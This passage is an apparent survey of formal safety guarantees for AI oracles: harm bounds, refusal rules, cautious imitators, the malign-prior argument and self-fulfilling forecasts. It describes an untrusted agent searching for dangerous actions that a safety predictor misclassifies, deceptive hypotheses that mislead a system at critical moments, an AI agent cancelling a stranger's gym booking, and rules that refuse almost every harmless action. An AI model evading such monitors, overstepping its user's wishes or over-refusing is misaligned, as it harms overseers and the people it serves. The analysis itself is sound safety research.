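An α this small admits hypotheses that would make the oracle useless. For example, a program could copy the true one but add a 30-bit exception under which tomorrow's harmless action causes a disaster. It would start with about a billionth of the true program's weight, and no data collected before tomorrow could change that ratio. Even when the true program holds nearly all the weight, a billionth of it is far more than α, so the program with the exception stays in the plausible set and the maximum is close to 1. Bengio and colleagues list this kind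 of overcaution first among their open problems, since some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

Researchers disagree about how small the true model's prior weight would be in practice. When Michael Cohen presented the imitation result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human would have a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen replied that ordinary data would raise this weight quickly. He estimated that at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one would fail to predict even the paragraph he was writing. Christiano agreed that this might work for a while, but he wanted a formal argument for it because the theorem doesn't include that step.

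Cohen's reply suggests a practical remedy, which Cohen and colleagues describe informally. The system observes for a while before anyone relies on it, and the posterior at that point becomes the new prior. If hypotheses holding half of the competing weight fail at each observation, the weight of the true hypothesis roughly doubles each time, and about 1,000 observations make up for a handicap of 1,000 bits. If the true hypothesis then holds 0.2 of the weight and δ is 5 percent, α can be almost 0.01. This excludes the program with the 30-bit exception and limits the set to about 70 members if the top hypothesis holds 0.5. The remedy works badly when many rivals each differ from the truth at only one moment, because each observation then eliminates just one of them. The designers also have to guess the 0.2, since they cannot tell from the posterior which hypothesis is true.

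Statisticians have a version of the floor that does not need the guess. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) applies it to problems such as counting the coloured balls in an urn, where each draw changes the odds for the next. The method keeps a hypothesis as long as its posterior exceeds δ times its own prior. It keeps the true hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever that hypothesis's prior was. In the paper's example of 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that most were green. A bad prior widened the range of remaining answers but did not make it invalid.

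This works well for an urn because there are few possible totals and the draws soon rule most of them out. With computer programs, a rule that doesn't depend on absolute weight would keep every alarmist copy of the truth, even one whose exception took a million bits to write. Using α excludes such copies but requires guessing the prior. Since both rules depend on the same floor, designers could require a hypothesis to pass both without increasing δ. They could also permanently discard any hypothesis that fails once, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do in the urn problem.

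Bengio and colleagues measured how α affects the bound in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten yes-or-no values, and a reward above a set threshold counts as harm. With 1,024 possible strings and equal priors, a 95 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. Over 10,000 runs of random choices, the bound held far more often at large α than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous options. For options with a true harm probability of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. So a designer who raised α because the bound nearly always held would lose protection mainly against the most dangerous actions.

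## Refusing to answer

A harm bound prevents harm only if a rejection rule uses it to block answers. When the rule blocks an answer, the system abstains, meaning it returns no answer.

Engineers have studied such rules since the 1950s. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, asked when a machine should reject a smudged letter and pass it to a person instead of guessing. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of d, the expected penalty for guessing is the probability that the guess is wrong, so the machine should reject whenever that probability exceeds d. Chow proved in 1970 that rules of this form make the fewest errors possible for any given rate of rejection, provided the machine uses the exact probabilities. The clinic's oracle has only estimates, and its estimate of 2.2 percent would have fallen below a limit of 5 percent even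 if the true risk was 10 percent.

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied learners that start without the right probabilities. With high probability, every answer such a learner gives must be accurate, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. After each "I don't know", it observes the outcome. Suppose exactly one of 50 common medicines clashes with the clinic's new drug, and the clash always shows. The oracle keeps a list of the medicines that could be the one that clashes. If they all imply the same result for a patient, it gives that answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least one medicine. The oracle never makes a mistake and refuses at most 49 times, even if someone picks the patients to cause as many refusals as possible.

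Refusing to answer works because somebody finds out what happens in the cases the oracle refused. When a rule blocks an action as dangerous, however, usually nobody finds out whether it was. The harm bounds from 2024 also don't limit the number of refusals.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in the ten-option simulation with the hidden string. The simulation is a standard bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The agent can see each option's ten yes-or-no features. An option's average reward is the number of positions where both the option and the hidden string have a "yes", and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each reward. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings and updates them after every reward.

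An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but the bandit explodes and ends it if a reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold, about 4.1, is the average reward expected of the best option. Options with high average rewards are therefore also dangerous, which is meant to imitate a user whose profits conflict with safety. The agent picks options at random but favours those with higher expected rewards, and an option whose expected reward is 2 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

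The following figures show what would happen to an agent that pulled the same option every time, with the threshold at 4.1.

| Average reward of the option | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% | 41 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 45% | almost 100% | 9 |

Some risk pays, but beyond a point the agent dies too early to collect.

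Bengio and colleagues compared four rejection rules, each of which forbids an option if its estimated chance of explosion exceeds a limit C. If a rule forbids all ten options, the episode ends. One rule is given the true hidden string, to show what perfect knowledge would achieve. Another averages over the posterior. The other two use the harm bounds, one with the cautious hypothesis from the bound for independent data and the other with the maximum over the plausible set. The team ran 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

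| Rule | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (cheating) | Near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true risk |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because the rule rarely rejects anything | Rises with the extra risk, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Plausible set, middling α | Sometimes more than with the average, sometimes fewer | Sometimes lower than with the average, sometimes higher |
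| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because the rule rejects almost everything |
| Cautious hypothesis | Few, as with α near 0 | Low, as with α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge of the risks did not prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each pull separately. In the worst case that the limit allows, every pull carries a 10 percent risk and the agent dies in about 93 percent of episodes (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). With the threshold at 4.1, the most dangerous option that the cheating rule accepts has an average reward of 2, which gives a death rate of about 35 percent. To keep the risk over a whole episode below 10 percent for any set of options, C would have to be about 0.004.

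### Why the guaranteed rule refused almost everything

The theorem for dependent data guarantees that the plausible-set estimate is no lower than the true risk with a probability of at least 1 − α ÷ (the prior weight of the truth), which here is 1 − 1,024α. This bound falls to zero when α is 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that value or above.

An α below 1/1,024 admits every hypothesis at the start, because all 1,024 have equal weight and even the last in the ranking holds 1/1,024 of the total. One of them is the string of ten yeses, under which every feature of every option pays off, so the rule evaluates each option as if that hypothesis were true. For an option with four features, this gives an estimated 45 percent chance of explosion, while the posterior average is about 7 percent.

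At C = 0.1, only options with at most two features can pass at the start, and about one option in 18 has so few. In 57 percent of episodes, none of the ten options passes, and the episode ends before the first pull. At C = 0.01, this happens in 90 percent of episodes. The rule based on the posterior average would allow at least one option in 99 percent of episodes at C = 0.1. Before the first pull, all weights are equal, so the cautious-hypothesis rule picks the hypothesis that predicts the most harm and gives the same estimates as the plausible-set rule. This helps explain why the two rules behaved so similarly, even though the experiment's data violate the cautious-hypothesis rule's assumptions.

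Refusing also slows learning, because the options that pass have few features and so reveal little about the hidden string. Evidence accumulates slowly even for an agent that can pull any option. If a hypothesis is wrong by 1 about an option's average reward, each pull of that option shifts the log odds against it by 0.5 on average. A 95 percent guarantee requires reducing the hypothesis from equal weight to roughly 1/20,000 of the true hypothesis's weight, which takes about 20 of the 25 pulls. A hypothesis that is wrong by 2 takes about five.

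Bengio calls these simulations "toy settings", chosen because a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. They also put the cautious rules at a disadvantage, since the agent can't observe anything before it acts. The results are still discouraging. When α was small enough for the theorem to apply, the agent hardly acted. At intermediate values it acted more, but the theorem no longer applied and the rule didn't consistently do better than a plain average.

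Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one way to limit overcaution. In the bandit, a mentor who pulled safe options with many features could rule out the all-yes string without risk to the agent. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which can lose any amount. The algorithm chooses a trusted region of situations and, within it, commits unless the evidence already establishes harm. It can therefore act sooner than the plausible-set rule, which blocks an action until the evidence has excluded every hypothesis that predicts too much harm. If situations arrive independently and similar ones give similar rewards, the agent's average shortfall compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero. This guarantee covers only the average over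 many steps, so it is weaker than a limit on the risk of each action.

### Comparing an answer with silence

The rejection rule in the 2026 paper asks how much an answer adds to the risk. For each answer, the system estimates the probability of the harm event if it releases the answer and again if it stays silent. It converts both to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Bengio and colleagues withhold the answer if

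log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α.

Here α is a limit on added risk, unrelated to the α that determines the plausible set. The estimates depend on the question and, optionally, on earlier questions. If the answer reduces the risk, the difference counts as zero.

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With α = 1, the rule withholds an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to five in a million but releases one that raises a risk from 50 to 60 percent. The rule is therefore stricter about harms that would be very unlikely without the oracle than about those that are already likely.

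Comparing the risk of answering with the risk under silence can also catch some dangerous answers that pass a fixed limit. The rule relies on the predictor's estimate of the posterior average, which can hide a dangerous minority hypothesis. In the earlier example, the average was only 1.9 percent although the true risk was 90 percent, so the action passed a 5 percent limit. If the risk under silence is 0.1 percent, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 3, and a rule with α = 1 withholds it. The comparison works less well when the background risk is higher. An answer that raises the average from 5 to 7 percent adds only 0.36 to the log-odds and passes.

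### When silence does harm

Suppose a doctor asks whether to give the clinic's drug to a patient with a severe infection. Without the drug, 40 percent of such patients die. With it, 10 percent die, including 1 percent who die from a reaction to the drug.

A rule that compares answering with silence can handle an emergency if the harm event is "the patient dies", because the correct answer reduces that risk and the rule releases it. But if designers worried about side effects define the harm event as "the patient dies from a drug reaction", the same answer raises the risk from almost zero to 1 percent. The rule then works as designed and withholds the answer, because the harm event excludes deaths caused by silence, and 30 more patients in every hundred die.

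The comparison is with permanent silence, so even with the right harm event, a system that stays silent in every emergency adds no risk by definition, though 40 percent of the patients die. Errors in the estimates make this worse, because the designers are supposed to allow for them by choosing a low α, which makes false alarms more common. In an emergency, each false alarm can withhold an answer that would have saved someone.

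The older models also assign a fixed value to abstaining. Chow assigns a loss of d to every rejection, *Learning When Not to Learn* sets the reward for abstaining at 0, and the bandit ends the episode. In an emergency, the harm from not answering depends on the patient and may grow by the minute. Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice and that nothing happens by default when the system abstains. They say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious fallback. In the clinic, this could mean calling a specialist immediately instead of leaving the doctor without an answer. The designers would then have to show that the fallback is safe, because it replaces abstaining in the comparison.

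### How acceptable answers add up

Suppose the harm event has a probability of one in a million if the oracle stays silent, and each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If α is 0.05, every answer passes easily. If the effects add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and brings the risk to about 2 percent.

Most of this increase comes late. After 500 answers, the risk is about 1 in 6,700, but after 1,400 it is above 50 percent. Including the history of earlier questions does not solve the problem, because the system then compares each answer with a risk that the earlier answers have already raised. By the thousandth answer, the risk if the system stays silent is about 2 percent, and one more answer barely changes it.

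Effects add in log-odds when each answer multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor, as successive steps of one plan might. The total risk from unrelated answers grows much more slowly. If each answer adds a separate one-in-a-hundred-million chance of harm, 1,000 answers raise the total from one in a million to about 11 in a million. So whether a thousand harmless-looking answers are acceptable depends on whether they contribute to the same outcome.

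The rule can fail when two differently worded questions have the same dangerous answer. The system applies the rule to each question while holding its treatment of the other fixed. If the predictor predicts that the other question will be answered, withholding this answer makes no difference, so the measured increase is zero. The same reasoning applies to the other question, so the system can release both answers even though withholding both would have prevented the harm.

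A system can also release a dangerous recipe in two halves that are each harmless alone. It can detect the danger of the second half if it has a record of releasing the first. But the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the surrounding program has to supply the history, which is difficult if the halves go to different accounts. Refusals can themselves reveal information. If a poisoner asks about ten doses and the system answers for nine, the refusal suggests which dose is dangerous.

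### Programs that turn answers into actions

A short program can turn an oracle into an agent. It queries the oracle for the command most likely to achieve a goal, runs the command, adds the result to the next query and repeats. Small increases in log-odds compound when the oracle's answers contribute to the same outcome, which is likely here because the combined system pursues one goal over many steps.

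Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man moved up to third place, but when he asked the agent to undo the change, it could not. An oracle might have answered "yes, because anyone can cancel anyone's booking" and left the decision to him. A program that automatically carried out the oracle's suggestions would have caused the same harm. A rejection rule would have helped only if the harm event covered something as minor as cancelling a stranger's booking.

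Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents around their predictor, and they give it a supervisory role in these systems. In Lu and Bengio's example, a separate program, which may be an untrusted AI agent, plans the work and proposes installing a patch to fix a software weakness. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the weakness, to interrupt an essential service, and to introduce a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with preset limits and allows the patch, requires further checks or human approval, or blocks the patch and uses a safer fallback.

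Such an agent can search for dangerous actions that the predictor wrongly classifies as safe. Suppose the predictor misses one in every 1,000 dangerous actions. If the agent tries 1,000 versions of a dangerous plan, and the errors are independent, it has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. The 2024 paper lists preventing such loopholes as an open problem, and the 2026 guarantee does not address them because it covers only the predictor.

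### A condition on the whole sequence

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a serious risk. They therefore also require that, if the predictor matched the posterior perfectly, all the answers the rule released during a deployment would together raise the log-odds of harm by no more than a chosen amount, A, compared with never answering. This condition does not follow from the limit on single answers, so designers must check or assume it for their own harm event and way of using the system. If it fails, even a perfectly trained predictor counts as dangerous. The theorem about training takes this standard of danger as given and does not show that the condition holds.

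To establish the condition, the designers need a proof of how the increases that the rule measures for each answer relate to the effect of the whole sequence. For a deployment of limited length, they could then divide A among the answers. If A is 1 and the system will give 1,000 answers, each may add at most 0.001, and a one-in-a-million risk rises to at most 2.7 in a million. Alternatively, the system could keep a running total and stop answering once it reaches 1, so answers that add no risk would not count toward the limit. Bengio and colleagues leave the details of running totals to future work, along with resets between episodes and limits that change over time.

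Both methods require that the combined effect never exceeds the sum of the measured increases, and the two questions with the same dangerous answer break this requirement. For a fixed list of questions, the system could avoid the problem by judging each answer given all the earlier ones and assuming silence afterwards. Each comparison would then start from the risk at which the previous one ended, so the changes would add up exactly to the difference in risk between giving all the answers and staying silent throughout. The proof would be harder for real users, who choose each question after reading the previous answer, because the overall risk is then an average over many possible conversations.

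The estimates would also have to be extremely accurate. When the risk is one in a million, raising the log-odds by 0.001 raises the probability by only about one in a billion, so an error that small would use up the whole allowance for an answer. A public system that gives a billion answers would have an allowance per answer a million times smaller, so giving every answer an equal allowance is realistic only for short deployments. Keeping a running total could work for longer deployments, but only if the predictor can reliably recognise the many answers that add no risk.

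## Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

Every rejection rule relies on the predictor's estimates. Bayesian prediction is very accurate on average, and a standard theorem limits its total error over an infinite sequence of predictions, even when the data are dependent. But it does not limit when the errors occur, and a few errors at the wrong moments can cause a disaster.

### A budget of errors

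Suppose the system predicts each observation by averaging over its hypotheses according to their posterior weights. The error of a prediction is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the system's. If the true hypothesis h* is on the list, then

expected total error ≤ ln(1 ÷ P(h*)).

This follows from the probability the system gave to the whole sequence of observations, which is the product of its successive predictions. Under Bayes' rule, this probability is the average of the probabilities the hypotheses gave to the sequence, weighted by their priors. Since h* contributes to that average, the system's probability is at least P(h*) times the true one. The ratio of the true probability to the system's is therefore at most 1 ÷ P(h*), and the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln(1 ÷ P(h*)). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the expected value of this logarithm is the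 expected total error, which has the same bound.

For a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit on total error is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats (the unit of error when using natural logarithms). Giving a probability of 0.01 to an event that was certain adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so the limit allows 15 such errors. Over a million answers, the average error from these would be only 0.00007 nats. An inspector who checked 1,000 of the answers at random would miss all 15 errors about 98.5 percent of the time. Yet these could be the only 15 times the clinic asked about a drug that was certain to kill the patient.

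A system can predict well on ordinary questions and fail on the critical ones if a false hypothesis starts with more weight than the true one and disagrees with it only there. Suppose the data have ruled out every hypothesis except the true one, which has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a false one with a prior of 2⁻²⁰. The two disagree only on a few critical questions, where harm is certain but the false hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.01. Ordinary data doesn't change the odds, which stay at 2⁸⁰ to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. Each time harm follows a critical question, the odds fall by a factor of 100, so the system still reports a risk of 1 to 2 percent on the first twelve critical questions, then 46 percent on the thirteenth. If nobody observes the outcomes, it reports 1 percent every time.

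Such rivals can arise from ordinary causes. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis that predicts whether harm occurs with one that predicts whether the records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If the recording fails, the data still match the records, and the true hypothesis, the one about actual harm, tends to lose weight. A plausible set with a small enough α probably contains both hypotheses until the first failure. If the true one counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can try to avoid tampering before any has happened.

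### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, could favour rival hypotheses that deviate deliberately. This prior includes every computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and collects objections to it.

The argument assumes that some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Some of these beings would want to influence other universes and would realise that a predictor elsewhere might be using their universe's program as a hypothesis. They could then arrange for part of their universe to produce the same data we observe, which would keep that program's weight high. Once the predictor relied on the program, they could change its output to influence an important decision.

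Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe and a place in it from which to read the predictions. He starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, which takes only a few bytes to write. He considers 1,000 bytes small next to the million or so bytes of information behind an important decision. But the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference in their lengths, so a program 100 bytes longer than an honest one would have its weight reduced by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰ relative to it. The premise therefore shows that such programs are on the list, but not that they carry much weight.

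These hypotheses would also take an enormous time to run. The universal prior ignores running time, but a prior that penalised slow programs would give them less weight. Xu reports AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's reply that a fast program can still find and run slower ones. *Am I Confused About the "Malign Universal Prior" Argument?* (2024) raises a related doubt, that the beings could hardly understand a predictor with much more computing power than they have. A reply in the comments argues that the beings need only a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor uses, and that nearly every problem has solutions that differ greatly in efficiency. Christiano accepts that a predictor in this position is using its resources badly, and thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

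The beings' motives are harder to assess. Simulating other universes would take a lot of resources, and civilisations with different aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simulations could still be worthwhile because one set might influence many universes. Xu adds that a hundred equally influential civilisations could take turns, each intervening in 1 percent of cases. These replies show that such behaviour would be possible but give little reason to expect it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suspects that caring about other universes in this way may be a philosophical mistake.

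In Christiano's argument, the program that predicts correctly and then deviates contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide to deviate. The program therefore need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly, as it would be if someone had to write the deviation into it.

The honest program is also longer because it must specify both our universe and which of the many things in it produce the sensor's data. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy calls this second part a bridge rule, and she argues that deceptive hypotheses have an advantage because they specify it in fewer bits. The simulators would concentrate on beings who use predictors to make important decisions. Xu guesses that this lets them put a million to a billion times more weight on the relevant kind of predictor, and another thousand times more on important decisions. Together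 these factors would amount to about 30 to 40 bits.

Wyeth initially rejected the argument because the simulators must also specify which planet to imitate. He changed his mind after seeing that restricting attention to decision-makers already provides most of that specification. He is still unsure whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe the simulators' universe. He also notes that intelligent life would have to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late moment could take too many bits.

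John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out in a review of Xu's post that enough data must remove the deceptive programs' influence in any computable world, although this guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictor. Christiano replies that the programs can limit their deviations to important decisions that give no feedback. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which people use a predictor to find out what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. These people can act on a false prediction long before the year is over.

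Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about the same point. One argued that the total-error bound still holds if the list contains only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay well within that bound and choose when to make its false predictions. Wyeth expects interventions to become rare, because only so many moments to intervene can be described simply, but he thinks fear of them could influence a predictor for many years. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign in practice".

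That seems a reasonable guess about simulated civilisations, whose motives and computing power are pure speculation. But the weakness they would exploit also arises without them, in the cases of the rival with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and the faulty records. It would also affect the 2026 theorem, because Bengio and colleagues judge a predictor by the harm the posterior predicts. If deceptive hypotheses dominated the posterior, a predictor that matched it perfectly could give their false answers and still count as safe.

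### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Averaging the hypotheses' predictions fails in these cases because a rival hypothesis with most of the weight determines the answer. Cohen and colleagues instead designed an imitator that takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the human.

They illustrate this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The probability of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each pairing of client and feature, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the one the client wants.

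After 1,000 steps, the imitator still had several plausible models for the second client. The probabilities they assigned to one combination of features ranged from 11 to 44 percent, with the leading model at 22 percent, so the imitator chose that combination by itself with a probability of only 11 percent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of recommendations.

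The human's answers are the only evidence that changes the weights of the models. The imitator therefore stops learning about her behaviour in situations where it no longer asks, but by then the plausible models nearly agree. One theorem bounds the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time:

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24 ÷ w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, α is the number that determines the plausible set, and w is the prior weight of the true model. The sum can be finite even if the imitator never stops asking. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking forever, but less and less often.

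The bound is extremely loose. The travel example has 17 possible actions, including doing nothing, and α is 10⁻¹⁴, so the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. By a standard inequality, the bound only begins to rule out a question at every step once about that many steps have passed. The figure of 487 questions per run is much more encouraging, but it comes from a toy problem in which the models differ in only twelve numbers.

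The bound is loose partly because the system consults every plausible hypothesis. The total error of the Bayesian average grows with the logarithm of 1/w, but this bound grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, since α must be below w. For a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the average's total error is limited to 69 nats, while the limit on how often the system asks exceeds 10¹²¹. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

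While the true model stays in the plausible set, the probability that the imitator chooses an action on its own is never higher than the human's probability of taking it. If she would take a harmful action 1 percent of the time, the imitator takes it on its own at most 1 percent of the time. When the imitator asks her instead, she may take the action herself, which adds at most another 1 percent. The total for one step is therefore at most twice the human's probability, and zero if she would never take the action.

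This factor of two can compound when harm depends on a long sequence of actions, so Cohen and colleagues prove separately that an event that is unlikely enough with the human in control stays unlikely with the imitator. This limit is so weak that, with the travel example's numbers, the human's probability would have to be below about e^(−2.8 × 10¹⁷) to limit the imitator's to 1 percent, even for a single step. The imitator's behaviour also approaches the human's as its probability of asking falls, but this result also depends on the true model staying in the set.

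The theorems assume that the true model of the human is on a countable list and that the human is available whenever the imitator asks. The limit on unlikely events also requires that an action have the same effect whether the human or the imitator chose it. The human is the standard of safety, so nothing prevents the imitator from copying her mistakes.

### A false hypothesis that protects

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case among models that cover a fraction β of the posterior, and it makes use of hypotheses that predict well until it matters. Suppose some event has never happened. One false model matches the true world exactly until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing observed before the event can count against this model, so its weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight.

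If β is close enough to 1, the agent always consults the false model, under which any plan that immediately causes the event is worth nothing. So the agent chooses a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, lets its human mentor act. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) ÷ (c × w), where w is now the prior weight of the true world model. To get this bound, the designers only need a list of models broad enough to include the false copy, so recognising the event must not take more computation than the models are allowed.

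Suppose w is 0.01 and describing the event takes 30 extra bits, so c is about one in a billion. To keep the chance of failure below 5 percent, the group of models must cover all but about one part in two trillion of the posterior. The group then also contains false copies that predict zero reward after *harmless* new events with equally short descriptions. The agent leaves those events to the mentor too, at least until each has happened once.

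The agent also asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. At each step, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, but they give no rate for either result. In fully general environments, no agent can guarantee a limit on the total reward it loses while learning, because a single bad choice can be irreversible.

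The guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, but "heads" earns twice as much reward as "tails", so the agent learns to favour heads. An observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one will then eventually become 99 percent sure that the coin is biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is still unlikely to be the first to make the observer that sure, so the mentor usually makes the choice that does. An agent could similarly bring the world close to a disaster and leave an unsuspecting mentor to take the last step.

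### What a deceptive hypothesis can still do

Each time the imitator asks the human a question, the answer can lower the weight of a deceptive model. Suppose the human is certain to take some action, and a deceptive model with the same weight as the true model gives that action a probability of 0.01. The imitator asks 99 percent of the time, and each answer reduces the deceptive model's relative weight by a factor of 100. If α is 10⁻¹⁴, the deceptive model drops out of the plausible set after about seven answers.

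However, if many rival hypotheses each disagree at a different moment, the number of questions can grow with the number of hypotheses. In an emergency, having to ask even one question can do harm if the human is slow to respond.

A deceptive model can also influence the imitator without making it refuse. Suppose a doctor chooses equally often between two treatments, A and B, and a deceptive model predicts A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The lowest probabilities across the models are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the imitator asks the doctor the remaining 40 percent of the time, and she chooses each treatment in half of those cases. The patient ends up with A 30 percent of the time and B 70 percent. This stays within the limit of twice the doctor's own probability, but the shift would still benefit B's manufacturer. The deceptive model loses weight on average whenever the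 doctor answers, so it cannot skew the choices indefinitely.

A harm bound is less protected against false alarms because nobody learns whether a blocked action was safe. Asking a human helps only if the human knows the answer or can find out. A doctor can say which treatment she would choose but may not know whether a drug damages the heart after ten years.

All of these limits on deception fail if the true hypothesis leaves the plausible set. The rival with a head start of 2⁸⁰ would exclude the true hypothesis whenever α was above about 10⁻²⁴, and the system would then follow the rival without asking. In the discussion of Xu's post, one commenter proposed that an AI should stop whenever its considerations conflict. Kosoy replied that the AI would always stop if tiny conflicts counted, but ignoring them would let deceptive hypotheses win, because they could have astronomically more weight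 than the true one. Christiano estimated that such thresholds stop working once deceptive hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, so an honest hypothesis's description can be at most about 30 bits longer than theirs.

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the need for bridge rules and so should remove most of the deceptive hypotheses' head start, though she has not proved this. Christiano agrees it removes one of their advantages but doubts this alone would bring an honest hypothesis within 30 bits.

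## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The clinic's drug causes reactions at the same rate whether or not anybody publishes a forecast. But publishing a forecast can make a bank run more likely, because depositors who read that a run is likely withdraw their money. Suppose the chance of a run is 30 percent if the published forecast is below 50 percent, and 97 percent otherwise. An oracle would then be right whether it published 30 percent or 97 percent.

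This is performative prediction, and both forecasts are self-consistent, since each is still correct after depositors have reacted to it. In symbols, a forecast q is self-consistent if

q = P(event, if the oracle publishes q).

Call the right-hand side f(q), the reaction curve. The bank's curve has two self-consistent forecasts, but some curves have none. Suppose a dam has an 80 percent chance of failing if the forecast is below 50 percent, because nobody repairs it, and a 10 percent chance otherwise, because the forecast worries people enough to send engineers. No forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast below 50 percent is too low and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high.

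Both curves jump at 50 percent. If a reaction curve is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the probability, at least one self-consistent forecast must exist. At a forecast of 0 percent the true probability cannot be below the forecast, and at 100 percent it cannot be above it, so the two must be equal at some forecast. The dam has no self-consistent forecast only because its curve jumps. If its chance of failure instead fell steadily from 80 to 10 percent as the forecast rose from 40 to 60 percent, a forecast of about 49 percent would be correct. Real reaction curves may often be smooth, because they average over many people who become alarmed at different points. But a single official who sends engineers only when the forecast is 50 percent or more is enough to create a jump.

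If each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction of a point, exactly one forecast is self-consistent. Armstrong and O'Rorke's profit example has this property. For the company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the only self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

### What a reward for accuracy encourages

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. It gives a forecast of probability q a loss of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this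 assumption in 1956.

The assumption fails in the bank example. A self-consistent forecast q of a bank run has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at 30 percent and about 0.03 at 97 percent. Both forecasts are honest, but a forecaster selected for accuracy announces 97 percent, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

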